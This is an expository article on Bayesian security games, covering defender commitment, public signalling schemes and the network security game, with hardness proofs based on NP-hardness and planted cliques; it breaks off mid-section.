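# Bayesian network security games: defender signalling, equilibria and computational complexity

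## Security games, private information and computational difficulty

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few resources to protect every target, and an attacker, who chooses a target to strike. The resources may be guards, patrol boats or checkpoints, and the targets may be flights, airport terminals or the nodes of a computer network. The game is Bayesian when a fact that affects the payoffs is uncertain and the players assign probabilities to it. Researchers mainly ask how much an informed party should reveal to the others, and whether a computer can find the best way to reveal it in a reasonable time. The models have been used in practice since 2007, when Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California began deploying them. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) lists airport protection, air marshal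 scheduling, port patrols, fare inspection and patrols against poachers among the applications.

Xu (2018), in *Information as a Double-Edged Sword in Strategic Interactions*, gives the standard form of a security game, in which an attacker strikes one of *n* targets. Four numbers describe each target: the defender's and attacker's payoffs if it is struck while a resource covers it, and their payoffs if it is struck uncovered. Covering the struck target always raises the defender's payoff and lowers the attacker's. Targets that are not attacked do not affect either player's payoff.

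In a simple security game, a defender has one guard for two targets. An unguarded strike is worth 2 to the attacker at the first target and 1 at the second, a guarded strike is worth 0, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard always stands at the first target, the attacker strikes the second and gets 1. If the defender instead chooses at random each day, covering the first target with probability *x* and the second with probability 1 − *x*, a strike on the first gives the attacker 2(1 − *x*) on average and a strike on the second gives *x*. The defender does best by making these equal, at *x* = 2/3. The attacker then expects 2/3 from either target, a third less than against the predictable guard.

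A fixed choice such as "guard the first target" is a pure strategy, and a lottery over fixed choices is a mixed strategy. The probability that a given target has protection is its coverage, here 2/3 and 1/3. The attacker has a best lottery too: he strikes the first target with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, which secures him an average of 2/3 wherever the guard stands. (He goes more often for the cheaper target, because the defender guards the dearer one more heavily.)

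Both lotteries lead to the same number because the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The minimax theorem guarantees such a common number, called the value, in every finite zero-sum game. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds the value and the lotteries. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026), which applies the model to quantum computing, notes that a player therefore neither gains nor loses by announcing her lottery in advance.

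Outside zero-sum games, the announcement can matter a great deal. The table shows two rows of a game from Conitzer's 2016 paper, with the defender's payoff first in each pair.

| | Attacker plays A | Attacker plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender plays a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Defender plays b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players move at once, the defender prefers action a whatever the attacker does. The attacker foresees this and plays B, so the defender gets 2. If she can instead commit first to playing a and b with equal probability, the attacker expects 1/2 from either reply. By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in her favour and plays A, which gives her an expected 6.5. (Without the convention, she could play b slightly more often and get almost as much.) Commitment lets her gain from sometimes playing b, even though b is never her best reply.

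In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to her best plan and the attacker best responds. When neither player commits, the usual concept is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. As Conitzer puts it, the argument for assuming commitment is that the defender must act every day, while the attacker can watch for weeks and strike once. She can therefore build a reputation for randomizing in a particular way. This argument is weaker when the attacker cannot observe her actions well.

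Larger games raise a difficulty of size. With 10 guards and 100 targets there are about 17 trillion ways to place the guards, and a mixed strategy attaches a probability to each. Fortunately the payoffs depend on far less. If the attacker strikes target *i* with probability $y_i$ and the coverage of that target is $x_i$, the defender's expected payoff is

$$\sum_i y_i\,\bigl[x_i\,U_c(i) + (1-x_i)\,U_u(i)\bigr],$$

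where $U_c(i)$ and $U_u(i)$ are her payoffs from a strike on the target when it is covered and uncovered. A hundred coverage numbers thus do the work of 17 trillion probabilities. When any guard can stand anywhere, every list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sums to no more than 10 is achievable, and an algorithm can quickly turn it back into a lottery over a small number of placements. Scheduling constraints complicate this, since an air marshal who flies out must also fly back. The short description also leaves out correlations between targets. That does no harm while the attacker sees nothing of the day's placement, but a leak about the outbound flight would tell him something about the return.

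### Three kinds of uncertainty

The word "Bayesian" covers several situations that are easy to run together, because each enters the mathematics as a random variable with known odds.

A state of nature is a fact that affects payoffs and that no player chooses. For example, one of two servers has a flaw, and neither the attacker nor the defender knows which. Both know the prior, which is the probability of each possibility before they receive any further information. A third party, perhaps the software vendor, knows which server has the flaw. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (Dughmi, 2018) introduced a graph model in which the state of nature is the identity of the vulnerable node.

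A type is a player's private information about his or her own payoffs. For example, the attacker may be a thief who wants the first target or a vandal who likes both equally. He knows which he is, but the defender knows only how common each type is. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) defines a simple version of such a game. The defender assigns her resources knowing the distribution of types, and the attacker chooses a target after learning his own type. The attacker's payoffs vary with his type, while the defender's depend only on which target he chooses and whether she covered it. In other models, the defender has types as well.

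The defender's hidden move is a separate case. She has drawn lots and knows that the guard is at the first target today. An attacker who has watched her for long enough knows the coverage probabilities, 2/3 and 1/3, but not today's draw.

| What is uncertain | Who knows it | What the others know | Who sets the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of nature | An informed party, often outside the contest | The prior | Nobody |
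| Attacker's type | The attacker | The distribution of types | Nobody |
| Defender's hidden move | The defender | The coverage, if she has committed to it | The defender |

The last column matters most for what an informed party can do. Someone who releases information about a state of nature cannot change its probabilities, but a defender who releases information about her own deployment, for instance by posting a warning of inspectors who may or may not be there, can adjust the deployment and the warnings together. She has nothing to reveal about the attacker's type, but it still affects her choice of signals, since a warning that deters a thief may not deter a vandal.

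The equilibrium without commitment must also be refined when players have types. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) defines a Bayes-Nash equilibrium as one in which no player of any type can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy while all the others keep theirs. In this example, neither the thief nor the vandal can gain by changing strategy, and the defender cannot gain by changing her lottery, given the mixture of the two attackers.

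### Signals and beliefs

A signal is a message whose probability depends on something the recipient does not know. It carries information only through the signalling scheme, the rule that gives the probability of each signal in each circumstance. An informed party, called the principal, designs the scheme, announces it in advance and then follows it. The principal is the defender in some models and a third party in others. Signals can be public, sent to every player, or private, sent to a single player.

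Xu retells an example devised by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow. A prosecutor knows whether a defendant is guilty. The judge knows only that a third of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge would acquit everyone without further information, and would convict only the guilty third with full disclosure. The prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as possible, commits to announcing "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones.

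Out of 600 defendants, 200 are guilty and 400 innocent. The announcement "guilty" falls on all 200 of the guilty and on 200 of the innocent, so a judge who hears it puts the probability of guilt at one half and convicts. The other 200 defendants are certainly innocent and go free. The prosecutor wins two cases in three, although the judge understands the scheme perfectly and reasons without error. (To avoid relying on a tie, the prosecutor would accuse slightly fewer than half of the innocent.)

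The judge's revised belief is the posterior. Let $\lambda(\theta)$ be the prior probability of state $\theta$ and $\varphi(\theta,\sigma)$ the probability that the scheme sends signal $\sigma$ in that state. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

$$x_\sigma(\theta)=\frac{\lambda(\theta)\,\varphi(\theta,\sigma)}{\sum_{\theta'}\lambda(\theta')\,\varphi(\theta',\sigma)}.$$

For "guilty" this is 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), or 1/2. Under every scheme, the posteriors average to the prior when weighted by how often each signal occurs. Here, 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. Conversely, Dughmi points out that any collection of beliefs that averages to the prior comes from some scheme. Designing signals therefore amounts to choosing how to split the prior into posteriors, and with *M* states of nature an optimal scheme never needs more than *M* + 1 signals.

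All of this depends on the prosecutor's sticking to the scheme. A prosecutor who was free to choose would call every innocent defendant "guilty". The judge would expect that, ignore the word and acquit everyone. Without commitment, the model is the classical signalling game, which *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) lists among the common models of defensive deception. In that game the sender chooses a message after learning her type, so every message must be in her interest when she sends it. A committed scheme has to benefit her only on average, which gives her more options. The argument for assuming commitment is again reputation, since a defender who issues warnings daily can become known for how often they are true. The classical game is the better model where no such record can form.

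### What makes a problem hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Computer scientists use this as a rough test of whether an algorithm is practical. For a security game, the relevant size is the number of targets, not the enormous number of possible deployments.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. In 3-SAT, the standard example, an instance is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false variables (or their negations) to be true, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The usual way to prove this is a reduction, a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance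 of a problem already known to be NP-hard into an instance of the new one, so that solving the new problem would also solve the old.

Conitzer's 2016 paper gives a short NP-hardness proof. It starts from the hard problem of deciding, given a set and a list of triples of its elements, whether some of the triples cover every element exactly once. Conitzer turns each triple into two defender moves that the attacker cannot tell apart and one attacker move, then sets the payoffs so that the defender can obtain a positive payoff exactly when such a cover exists. A fast algorithm for computing the defender's best plan would therefore also solve this problem quickly. As with every NP-hardness proof, the conclusion that no fast algorithm exists requires that P differ from NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved this, and The News International's *AI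 and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved in late November.

A hard problem may have good approximate solutions. An additive approximation guarantees a payoff within some amount ε of the best possible, with payoffs scaled to a fixed range so that ε means something. Three abbreviations describe how the cost of an approximation grows:

- A PTAS, or polynomial-time approximation scheme, reaches any chosen ε in time polynomial in *n*, but the power may depend on ε. A running time of $n^{1/\varepsilon}$ qualifies.
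- An FPTAS (the F is for "fully") is polynomial in 1/ε as well, as in $(n/\varepsilon)^2$.
- A QPTAS needs quasi-polynomial time for fixed ε, typically $n$ raised to a multiple of $\log n$. This grows faster than any polynomial and far more slowly than $2^n$.

With *n* = 1000 and ε = 0.1, the FPTAS in this list takes 100 million steps and the PTAS takes $10^{30}$. An algorithm with running time $n^{\log_2 n}$ also takes about $10^{30}$ steps. At a million targets, the PTAS takes $10^{60}$ steps and the $n^{\log_2 n}$ algorithm takes roughly $10^{120}$. Only the FPTAS would be practical at either size, so a proof that a PTAS exists does not guarantee that software using it will be practical.

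Some hardness results for signalling rely on the planted clique problem, which uses random instances, whereas NP-hardness concerns worst-case instances. Each pair of *n* nodes is joined by an edge independently with probability 1/2, and then *k* nodes are chosen at random and all joined to one another to form a clique. The task is to find this clique given only the finished graph. Quasi-polynomial-time algorithms can do this once *k* reaches $2\log n$, and polynomial-time algorithms can once *k* is of the order of $\sqrt{n}$ or more. The planted clique conjecture concerns values of *k* between these thresholds. Dughmi's version states that, for some *k* that grows faster than $\log^2 n$ and more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm finds the clique with a probability that stays above a fixed constant. For a graph of a million nodes, $\log^2 n$ is roughly 400 and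 $\sqrt{n}$ is 1000.

The conjecture has not been refuted. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of attempts have produced no polynomial-time method for cliques below the order of $\sqrt{n}$. It also cites proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail at these sizes, though these proofs do not cover every possible algorithm. Even if the conjecture is true, a polynomial-time reduction from the planted clique problem can rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for a signalling problem but not a quasi-polynomial one, because quasi-polynomial algorithms can find the clique.

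In late October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed in 1999 that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ time. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps, so the hypothesis allowed improvement only in the constant in the exponent. It is stronger than the assumption that P differs from NP, and hundreds of papers used it to prove sharper lower bounds. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a proof that a Claude research model found. That proof also has a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A month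 later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler argument in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Theorems that assume the ETH therefore rest on a false premise, but most need only a small change. The exponent in the new running time grows more slowly than $n$ but faster than $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed ε > 0. It is still consistent with the weaker assumption that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}})$ time. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that this assumption is equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, and show how older results carry over. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a formula of size *s* into an instance of size at most about $s^b$, the weaker hypothesis rules out algorithms that run in time $2^{O(N^{1/b-\varepsilon})}$ on instances of size *N*. Even if a reduction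 produces much larger instances, the hypothesis rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the target problem as long as the reduction runs in time $2^{O(s^\alpha)}$ for a fixed α below 1.

OpenAI's algorithm has not yet changed what can be computed in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. NP-hardness proofs and hardness proofs based on planted cliques do not rely on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), so they still hold.

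## The network security game and what a public signal does in it

The first proofs that good signals are hard to compute in zero-sum games concern a network security game that Dughmi introduced in 2014. The game is played on a graph that represents a communication network with $n$ nodes. Nature picks one node, $\theta$, uniformly at random, and every link at that node becomes vulnerable. The attacker wants to take down one of these links but can only do so from its other end, so he picks a node $a$ to strike and succeeds if a link joins $a$ to $\theta$. The defender picks a set $D$ of at most $d$ nodes to protect. Neither player knows $\theta$ when choosing.

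The attacker's payoff is

$$\mathcal{A}^{\theta}(a,D)=\mathbf{1}[\theta\text{ and }a\text{ share a link}]-\rho\,\bigl|D\cap\{\theta,a\}\bigr|.$$

The first term equals 1 if the graph has a link between $\theta$ and $a$, and 0 otherwise. The second term subtracts a fixed amount $\rho\ge 0$ for each of these two nodes the defender has protected. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's, so the game is zero-sum. Suppose $\theta$ is a file server and the attacker strikes a laptop linked to it. He gets 1 if the defender has protected neither machine, $1-\rho$ if she has protected one, and $1-2\rho$ if she has protected both.

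The game is an unrealistic model of real attacks in several ways. The defender earns $\rho$ for protecting the server even if the attacker strikes a printer instead, whereas in a standard security game only the struck target matters. The attacker has to strike something, even when he expects to lose by it. All links are worth the same. Dughmi chose these payoffs for a proof. They make it easy for the defender to protect any node that is too likely to be the site of the flaw or the target. An attacker who wants a high payoff therefore needs both probabilities to be spread over many nodes, with links between nearly all of them.

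### Why the equilibrium is easy to find

Suppose that both players hold the same belief about $\theta$, written as a list $x$ of $n$ probabilities. Let $y$ be the attacker's lottery over nodes and $z$ the defender's coverage, so that $z_i$ is the probability that she protects node $i$. Each $z_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to at most $d$. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix of the graph, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The attacker's expected payoff is then

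$$x^{\top}Ay-\rho\,(z^{\top}x+z^{\top}y).$$

Here $x^{\top}Ay$ is the probability that the attacker strikes a neighbour of $\theta$, $z^{\top}x$ is the probability that the defender has protected $\theta$, and $z^{\top}y$ is the probability that she has protected the node he strikes.

This formula differs from the definition only when the attacker strikes $\theta$ itself while the defender is protecting it. The set $D\cap\{\theta,a\}$ then contains a single node, so the attacker loses $\rho$ under the definition, but the matrix formula counts the node twice and subtracts $2\rho$. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) studies the game with $d=1$ and explicitly adopts the larger penalty. The two versions differ by $\rho\sum_i x_iy_iz_i$, which is small when the probabilities are spread over many nodes. Because this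 difference is linear in the coverage, the two versions are equally easy to solve. The figures below follow the matrix formula.

For a fixed belief $x$, a strike on node $a$ is worth $(Ax)_a-\rho\,x^{\top}z-\rho z_a$ to the attacker. The defender wants the best of his $n$ options to be as poor as possible, which is a linear program:

$$\min_{t,\,z}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad (Ax)_a-\rho\,x^{\top}z-\rho z_a\le t\ \text{ for every node } a,\qquad \sum_i z_i\le d,\qquad 0\le z_i\le 1.$$

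It has only $n+1$ unknowns, however many deployments there are. The smallest possible $t$ is the value of the game at belief $x$, written $\mathrm{val}(x)$.

Dughmi chose a zero-sum game partly for this reason. The designer of a signal has to predict the equilibrium that follows it, so if equilibria were intractable to compute, the signalling problem would be intractable too, for reasons that have little to do with signals. In the network security game, any remaining difficulty comes from choosing the signals.

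When the defender can protect only one node, the value has a simple form. Her best reply to a lottery $y$ is to protect the node with the largest $x_i+y_i$, which is the probability that node $i$ is vulnerable plus the probability that the attacker strikes it. Call this sum the load on node $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{val}(x)=\max_y\Bigl[x^{\top}Ay-\rho\max_i\,(x_i+y_i)\Bigr].$$

The attacker looks for a lottery that often hits a neighbour of $\theta$ without putting a heavy load on any one node.

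### Signals as splits of the prior

A public signal from a principal who knows $\theta$ changes what both players believe, and they then play the equilibrium for their new belief. (The signals are about $\theta$ alone, since in a zero-sum game the defender gains nothing from signals about her own deployment.) If signal $\sigma$ occurs with probability $\alpha_\sigma$ and leads to the posterior $x_\sigma$, the attacker's expected payoff is

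$$\sum_\sigma \alpha_\sigma\,\mathrm{val}(x_\sigma).$$

A principal who wants to help the attacker therefore looks for the split of the prior that makes this sum as large as possible.

A scheme induces a set of beliefs whose weighted average is the prior, and its payoff is the weighted average of $\mathrm{val}$ at those beliefs. The highest payoff any scheme can reach is the value at the prior of the concave envelope of $\mathrm{val}$, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below $\mathrm{val}$. In the prosecutor's example, the belief is the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor's payoff is 0 below one half and 1 from one half upwards. The envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability one half, then stays at 1. At the prior of 1/3 it equals 2/3, which matches the two convictions in three that the prosecutor obtains.

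The same picture shows why $M+1$ signals are always enough. With $M$ states of nature, a belief has $M-1$ free coordinates, because the probabilities sum to 1. The payoff adds one more, so the landscape lies in $M$ dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in $M$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $M+1$ of them. Dughmi's 2017 survey, *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, gives the slightly tighter bound of $M$. One signal is unnecessary because an optimal scheme's payoff lies on the upper surface of the region under the envelope, and a flat piece of that surface has only $M-1$ dimensions.

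In the network security game the states are the $n$ nodes, so a table of $n^2$ probabilities is enough to write down an optimal scheme. Bhaskar and colleagues formulate the problem of finding one as a linear program with infinitely many unknowns, one for each possible belief, and they prove that computing an optimal scheme for this game is NP-hard.

If $\mathrm{val}$ is concave, it coincides with its envelope and the principal should reveal nothing. If it is convex, the principal should reveal everything. In a security game it is often neither, because a public signal informs both the attacker and the defender. If the defender's coverage were fixed, better information could only help the attacker choose his target, so his payoff would be convex in the belief. If the attacker's lottery were fixed, better information could only help the defender choose what to protect, so the attacker's payoff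 would be concave. Which effect is stronger depends on the graph and the belief.

### A network of two cliques

Take eight nodes that form two cliques of four, with no link between the cliques. The defender protects one node, and $\rho=1$.

If the principal is silent, every node is vulnerable with probability 1/8. Any node the attacker strikes has three neighbours among the eight nodes, so he succeeds with probability 3/8. If he spreads his strikes evenly, each node has a load of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, and the value is 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8. The loads always sum to 2 across the eight nodes, so he cannot reduce the heaviest load below 1/4.

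Suppose instead that the principal announces which clique contains $\theta$. Each node in that clique is then vulnerable with probability 1/4. The attacker strikes the clique's nodes with equal probability and fails only when he hits $\theta$, so he succeeds with probability 3/4. Each load is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and the value is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.

The principal can also divide each clique into two pairs beforehand and announce the pair that contains $\theta$. Each of the four possible signals has probability 1/4. Each node in the announced pair is vulnerable with probability 1/2, so every node's posterior averages to 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which equals the prior. The attacker's best plan is to strike the other pair in the same clique, choosing each node with probability 1/2. Both nodes of that pair are linked to both nodes of the announced pair, so the attack always succeeds. Each of the clique's four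 nodes has a load of 1/2, and the value is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

If the principal names the vulnerable node, the defender protects it. The attacker can still attack a neighbour every time, but he incurs the full penalty of 1 and his net payoff is zero.

| What the principal announces | Chance that the strike hits a neighbour of θ | Heaviest load | Attacker's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
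| The clique | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A pair within the clique | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The node | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pair is better for the attacker than the clique because it removes his risk of wasting a strike on $\theta$, while the defender's chance of guessing well stays the same. (With the definition's single penalty for a node that is both vulnerable and struck, the four values are 9/64, 5/16, 1/2 and 0, in the same order.)

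No scheme gives the attacker more than 1/2. For any belief and any lottery, let $s$ be the larger of the two cliques' total loads, which lies between 1 and 2. The chance that $\theta$ and the struck node are in the same clique is at most $1-s+s^2/2$. Some node in the busier clique has a load of at least $s/4$, so the defender can lower the attacker's payoff by at least that much. The payoff is therefore at most $1-5s/4+s^2/2$, which is 1/4 at $s=1$, 1/2 at $s=2$, and never above 1/2 in between. This bound holds for every belief, so it also holds for any average over beliefs, and hence for any scheme.

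The defender cannot reduce the attacker's payoff below 0. When the belief is concentrated on one node, he strikes that node's neighbours and succeeds at least as often as she guesses right. When the belief is flatter, he spreads his strikes over the likelier clique to equalize the loads there, and his payoff is again at least 0. Full disclosure is therefore the best public scheme for the defender in this network, and partial disclosure is the best for the attacker.

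The reverse happens on other graphs, such as four nodes joined in two separate links, with $d=1$ and $\rho=1$ as before. If the principal is silent, a strike succeeds with probability 1/4 and every load is 1/2, so the attacker's value is −1/4. Naming the vulnerable node raises the value to 0, which is the attacker's best outcome. The defender does best when the principal announces only which link contains $\theta$. The two nodes in that link are each other's only neighbours, so the attacker can reach one only by striking the other. He succeeds half the time and both nodes carry a load of 1, so the value is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. Striking the other link does not help him, because the defender still protects $\theta$ half the time.

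So openness does not always favour the same side. In the cliques, an attacker who hears a vague warning can safely exploit it from nodes that are linked to every suspect but are not suspects themselves, whereas no such nodes exist when the links are separate.

The problem is interesting largely because signals must be public. If the principal could speak to one player in private, the best policy in a zero-sum game would be simple. Dughmi cites a result of Peski that the principal should tell the favoured player as much as possible and the opponent as little as possible. In the two-clique network, if only the defender learns $\theta$, she always protects it. The attacker, who doesn't know $\theta$, hits a neighbour with probability 3/8, loses 1 because she protects $\theta$, and loses another 1/8 on average for striking $\theta$ itself, so his value is −3/4. If only the attacker learns $\theta$,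 he strikes one of its neighbours at random. The defender then protects the vulnerable node with probability 1/8 and the struck node with probability 1/8, so his value is 3/4. Public signals can move his value only between 0 and 1/2.

Dughmi defends the restriction by arguing that many applications have a single shared channel and that equilibria are simpler when everyone holds the same belief. A published security advisory fits this description well because attackers read it too. A vendor who can warn customers privately before publication has more power than the model allows.

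### Whom the principal serves

In Dughmi's analysis of this game, the principal aims to maximize the attacker's payoff, the opposite of what most readers would expect from a party that knows where a network is weak. This aim is easy to miss because the theorems refer to maximizing "one player's" payoff. The journal version, *On the hardness of designing public signals* (Dughmi, 2019), keeps the objective of maximizing one player's equilibrium payoff.

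Dughmi gives two reasons for choosing such a narrow aim. First, most broader aims, such as maximizing a weighted sum of both players' payoffs, include it as a special case, so a hardness proof for the narrow aim also applies to them. Second, the best schemes for the two players together determine every payoff that public signals can achieve. A principal can get any payoff between the two extremes by running one scheme with some probability and the other the rest of the time. In the two-clique network, for instance, announcing the pair a quarter of the time and the node otherwise gives the attacker 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, the same as silence.

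For zero-sum games as a class, it makes no difference which player the principal favours. Exchanging the rows and columns of every payoff matrix and reversing all the signs turns the column player into the row player, so an algorithm that finds the best scheme for the column player in every zero-sum game can also find it for the row player. Rubinstein (2019), in *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!*, can therefore define the general problem with a signaller who favours one player, Alice.

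The argument does not apply to the network security game. Exchanging rows and columns there only changes which player comes first in the notation, so a principal who served the attacker still does. To help the defender, the principal must instead minimise the average of $\mathrm{val}$, which means finding the highest convex function that is nowhere above $\mathrm{val}$. This lower envelope can have quite a different shape from the upper envelope. In the two-clique network, the upper envelope comes from pairs and the lower envelope from single nodes.

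The hardness proofs for the game rely on the fact that the attacker does well when the signals gather nodes into large, densely linked groups, which are hard to find. A principal who serves the defender has no obvious reason to look for such groups, and neither Dughmi nor Bhaskar and colleagues prove that this principal's problem is hard in the network security game. A proof would need a separate reduction, perhaps from a problem about sparse groups, since a defender gains when the attacker has few places from which to reach the suspects.

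Some positive results cover a principal on the defender's side. The algorithm in *Signaling in Quasipolynomial time* (2014) allows any objective that depends on the posterior and the resulting equilibrium, as long as the game has few players and its payoff matrices are written out in full. The network security game's matrices can be written out in full when $d$ is a constant. The principal's problem can then be solved approximately in quasi-polynomial time, whichever player it concerns. A good additive approximation is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard to find, but it could still be hard in the weaker sense that the planted clique conjecture would imply.

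A faster algorithm follows from the work of Bhaskar and colleagues when every node has few links. They give a PTAS for a family of "extended security games", whose payoff is the sum of three parts: one that depends on both players' moves, one on the attacker's move and the state, and one on the defender's move and the state. The network security game with $d=1$ belongs to this family. The algorithm requires that the last part change only slightly when the belief at each node shifts slightly. They state the result for a principal who serves the row player, here the attacker, but the family is unchanged if the players swap roles. After the swap, the part that must change slowly is the one that records the links. If no node has more than $k$ links, shifting each node's probability by $\varepsilon$ changes the success rate of any strike by at most $k\varepsilon$. The same method therefore approximates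 the defender's best public scheme for fixed $k$ and $\rho$. The guarantee weakens on graphs where some nodes have very many links, as hubs in real networks do.

Two other works have an informed party on the defender's side, but the game is different. In *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*, by Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, the defender knows a "security state" that she does not control, and she can disclose information about it to the attacker as she assigns her resources. The attacker is the only audience, so there is no conflict between informing a friend and informing an enemy.

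*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) is closer to Dughmi's setting. In its model, an AI system knows the state of the world, while an attacker and a defender know only the prior. The paper proves that in some zero-sum games the system can help the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker by revealing information selectively, but not by revealing everything. Similarly, in the network of two separate links, the defender gains from a partial signal and loses from a full one. The paper notes that selective disclosure raises a computational difficulty.

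It also shows that, in some games, a principal who chooses each message after observing the state, always to maximize the defender's payoff, leaves her worse off than she would be with no principal. This happens because the attacker can anticipate the principal's choices and adjust his own play. A principal who commits to a scheme in advance can always commit to silence, so the best public scheme for the defender never leaves her worse off than having no principal.

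## Hardness proofs from hidden cliques in random graphs

The network of two cliques was small enough to solve by inspection. In a large network, a principal who serves the attacker has to sort the nodes into large, densely linked groups and announce which group contains $\theta$. Dughmi built graphs that divide almost entirely into such groups, but no known fast algorithm can find the groups. On these graphs, finding a good scheme is as hard as finding the groups, even though linear programming quickly solves the game that follows any given signal.

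The construction starts from a random graph that joins each pair of its $n$ nodes with probability 1/2. The dense groups that occur in such a graph by chance are small. Dughmi proves that links join at most slightly more than half of the pairs between any two sets that each have more than a certain multiple of $\log n$ nodes, and that this almost certainly holds for all such sets at once. If the principal can use only large groups, the attacker therefore succeeds at most about half the time, however the principal sorts the nodes, but hidden cliques raise that rate.

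### Many cliques instead of one

If the graph hides only one clique, a scheme could be nearly optimal without using it, because the clique is so small. In a graph of a million nodes, a clique of 600 contains $\theta$ with probability 0.0006, so a principal who found it could add less than a thousandth to the attacker's average payoff.

Dughmi therefore defined the planted clique cover problem. After drawing the random graph, one chooses $k$ nodes at random and joins them all to one another, then repeats this until there are $r$ cliques, which may overlap. The task is to recover a constant fraction of the cliques, such as a tenth, from the finished graph. With $r=3n/k$, a given node belongs to none of the cliques with probability about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, so the cliques cover about 95% of the nodes. For a million nodes and $k=600$, that takes 5,000 cliques.

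Recovering a constant fraction of many hidden cliques is no easier than recovering one. Suppose that some fast algorithm finds at least a tenth of the cliques in half of all such graphs. Someone who has a graph with a single hidden clique can plant the other $r-1$ cliques and run the algorithm on the result. The order in which the cliques were planted can't be determined from the finished graph, so the algorithm must find each clique, including the original, with the same probability, which is at least 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20. The original is easy to identify in the algorithm's list because it was already complete before the others were planted. A fast algorithm for the cover would therefore solve the planted clique problem with constant probability, which the planted clique conjecture rules out.

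The argument works for finding cliques but not for detecting them. Counting links is enough to detect a cover. A random graph of a million nodes has about 250 billion links, with a standard deviation of roughly 350,000. One clique of 600 nodes adds about 90,000 links, which is well within random variation, but 5,000 such cliques add about 450 million, more than 1,200 standard deviations. The symmetry argument fails for detection because planting $r-1$ cliques in both kinds of graph changes the problem to distinguishing $r$ cliques from $r-1$, and counting links only distinguishes $r$ cliques from none.

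### What the cliques are worth to the attacker

The reduction shows that a valuable scheme exists and turns any valuable scheme into a list of cliques. Dughmi sets $r=3n/k$ and chooses the defender's resources and the penalty so that $\rho d=k/150$.

For the first half, the principal announces a clique that contains $\theta$. If several do, the principal announces the first in a fixed order, so the announcement tells the attacker that $\theta$ is in the group of nodes that belong to this clique but to no earlier one. The attacker strikes a random node in that group. If the group has $s$ nodes, he misses only if he hits $\theta$ itself, which has probability $1/s$. The defender protects $\theta$ and the struck node each with probability at most $d/s$, so the attacker's expected penalty is at most $2\rho d/s$.

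Some groups may be small after earlier cliques have taken their share, and a small group exposes the attacker to a heavy penalty. But the principal announces a group of $s$ nodes with probability only $s/n$, so each group contributes at most $2\rho d/n$ to the average penalty, whatever its size. The cliques almost certainly cover at least 90% of the nodes. Adding up the groups gives the attacker at least

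$$0.9-\frac{2\rho d\,(r+1)}{n}-\frac{r}{n}\;\approx\;0.9-0.04-\frac{3}{k},$$

which Dughmi rounds down to 0.8.

### How the penalty forces the attacker to spread out

The second half starts from an arbitrary scheme that gives the attacker at least $0.5+\varepsilon$. Such a scheme need not involve cliques. It might use small dense groups that occur in the random graph by chance, and the penalty is meant to make those unprofitable.

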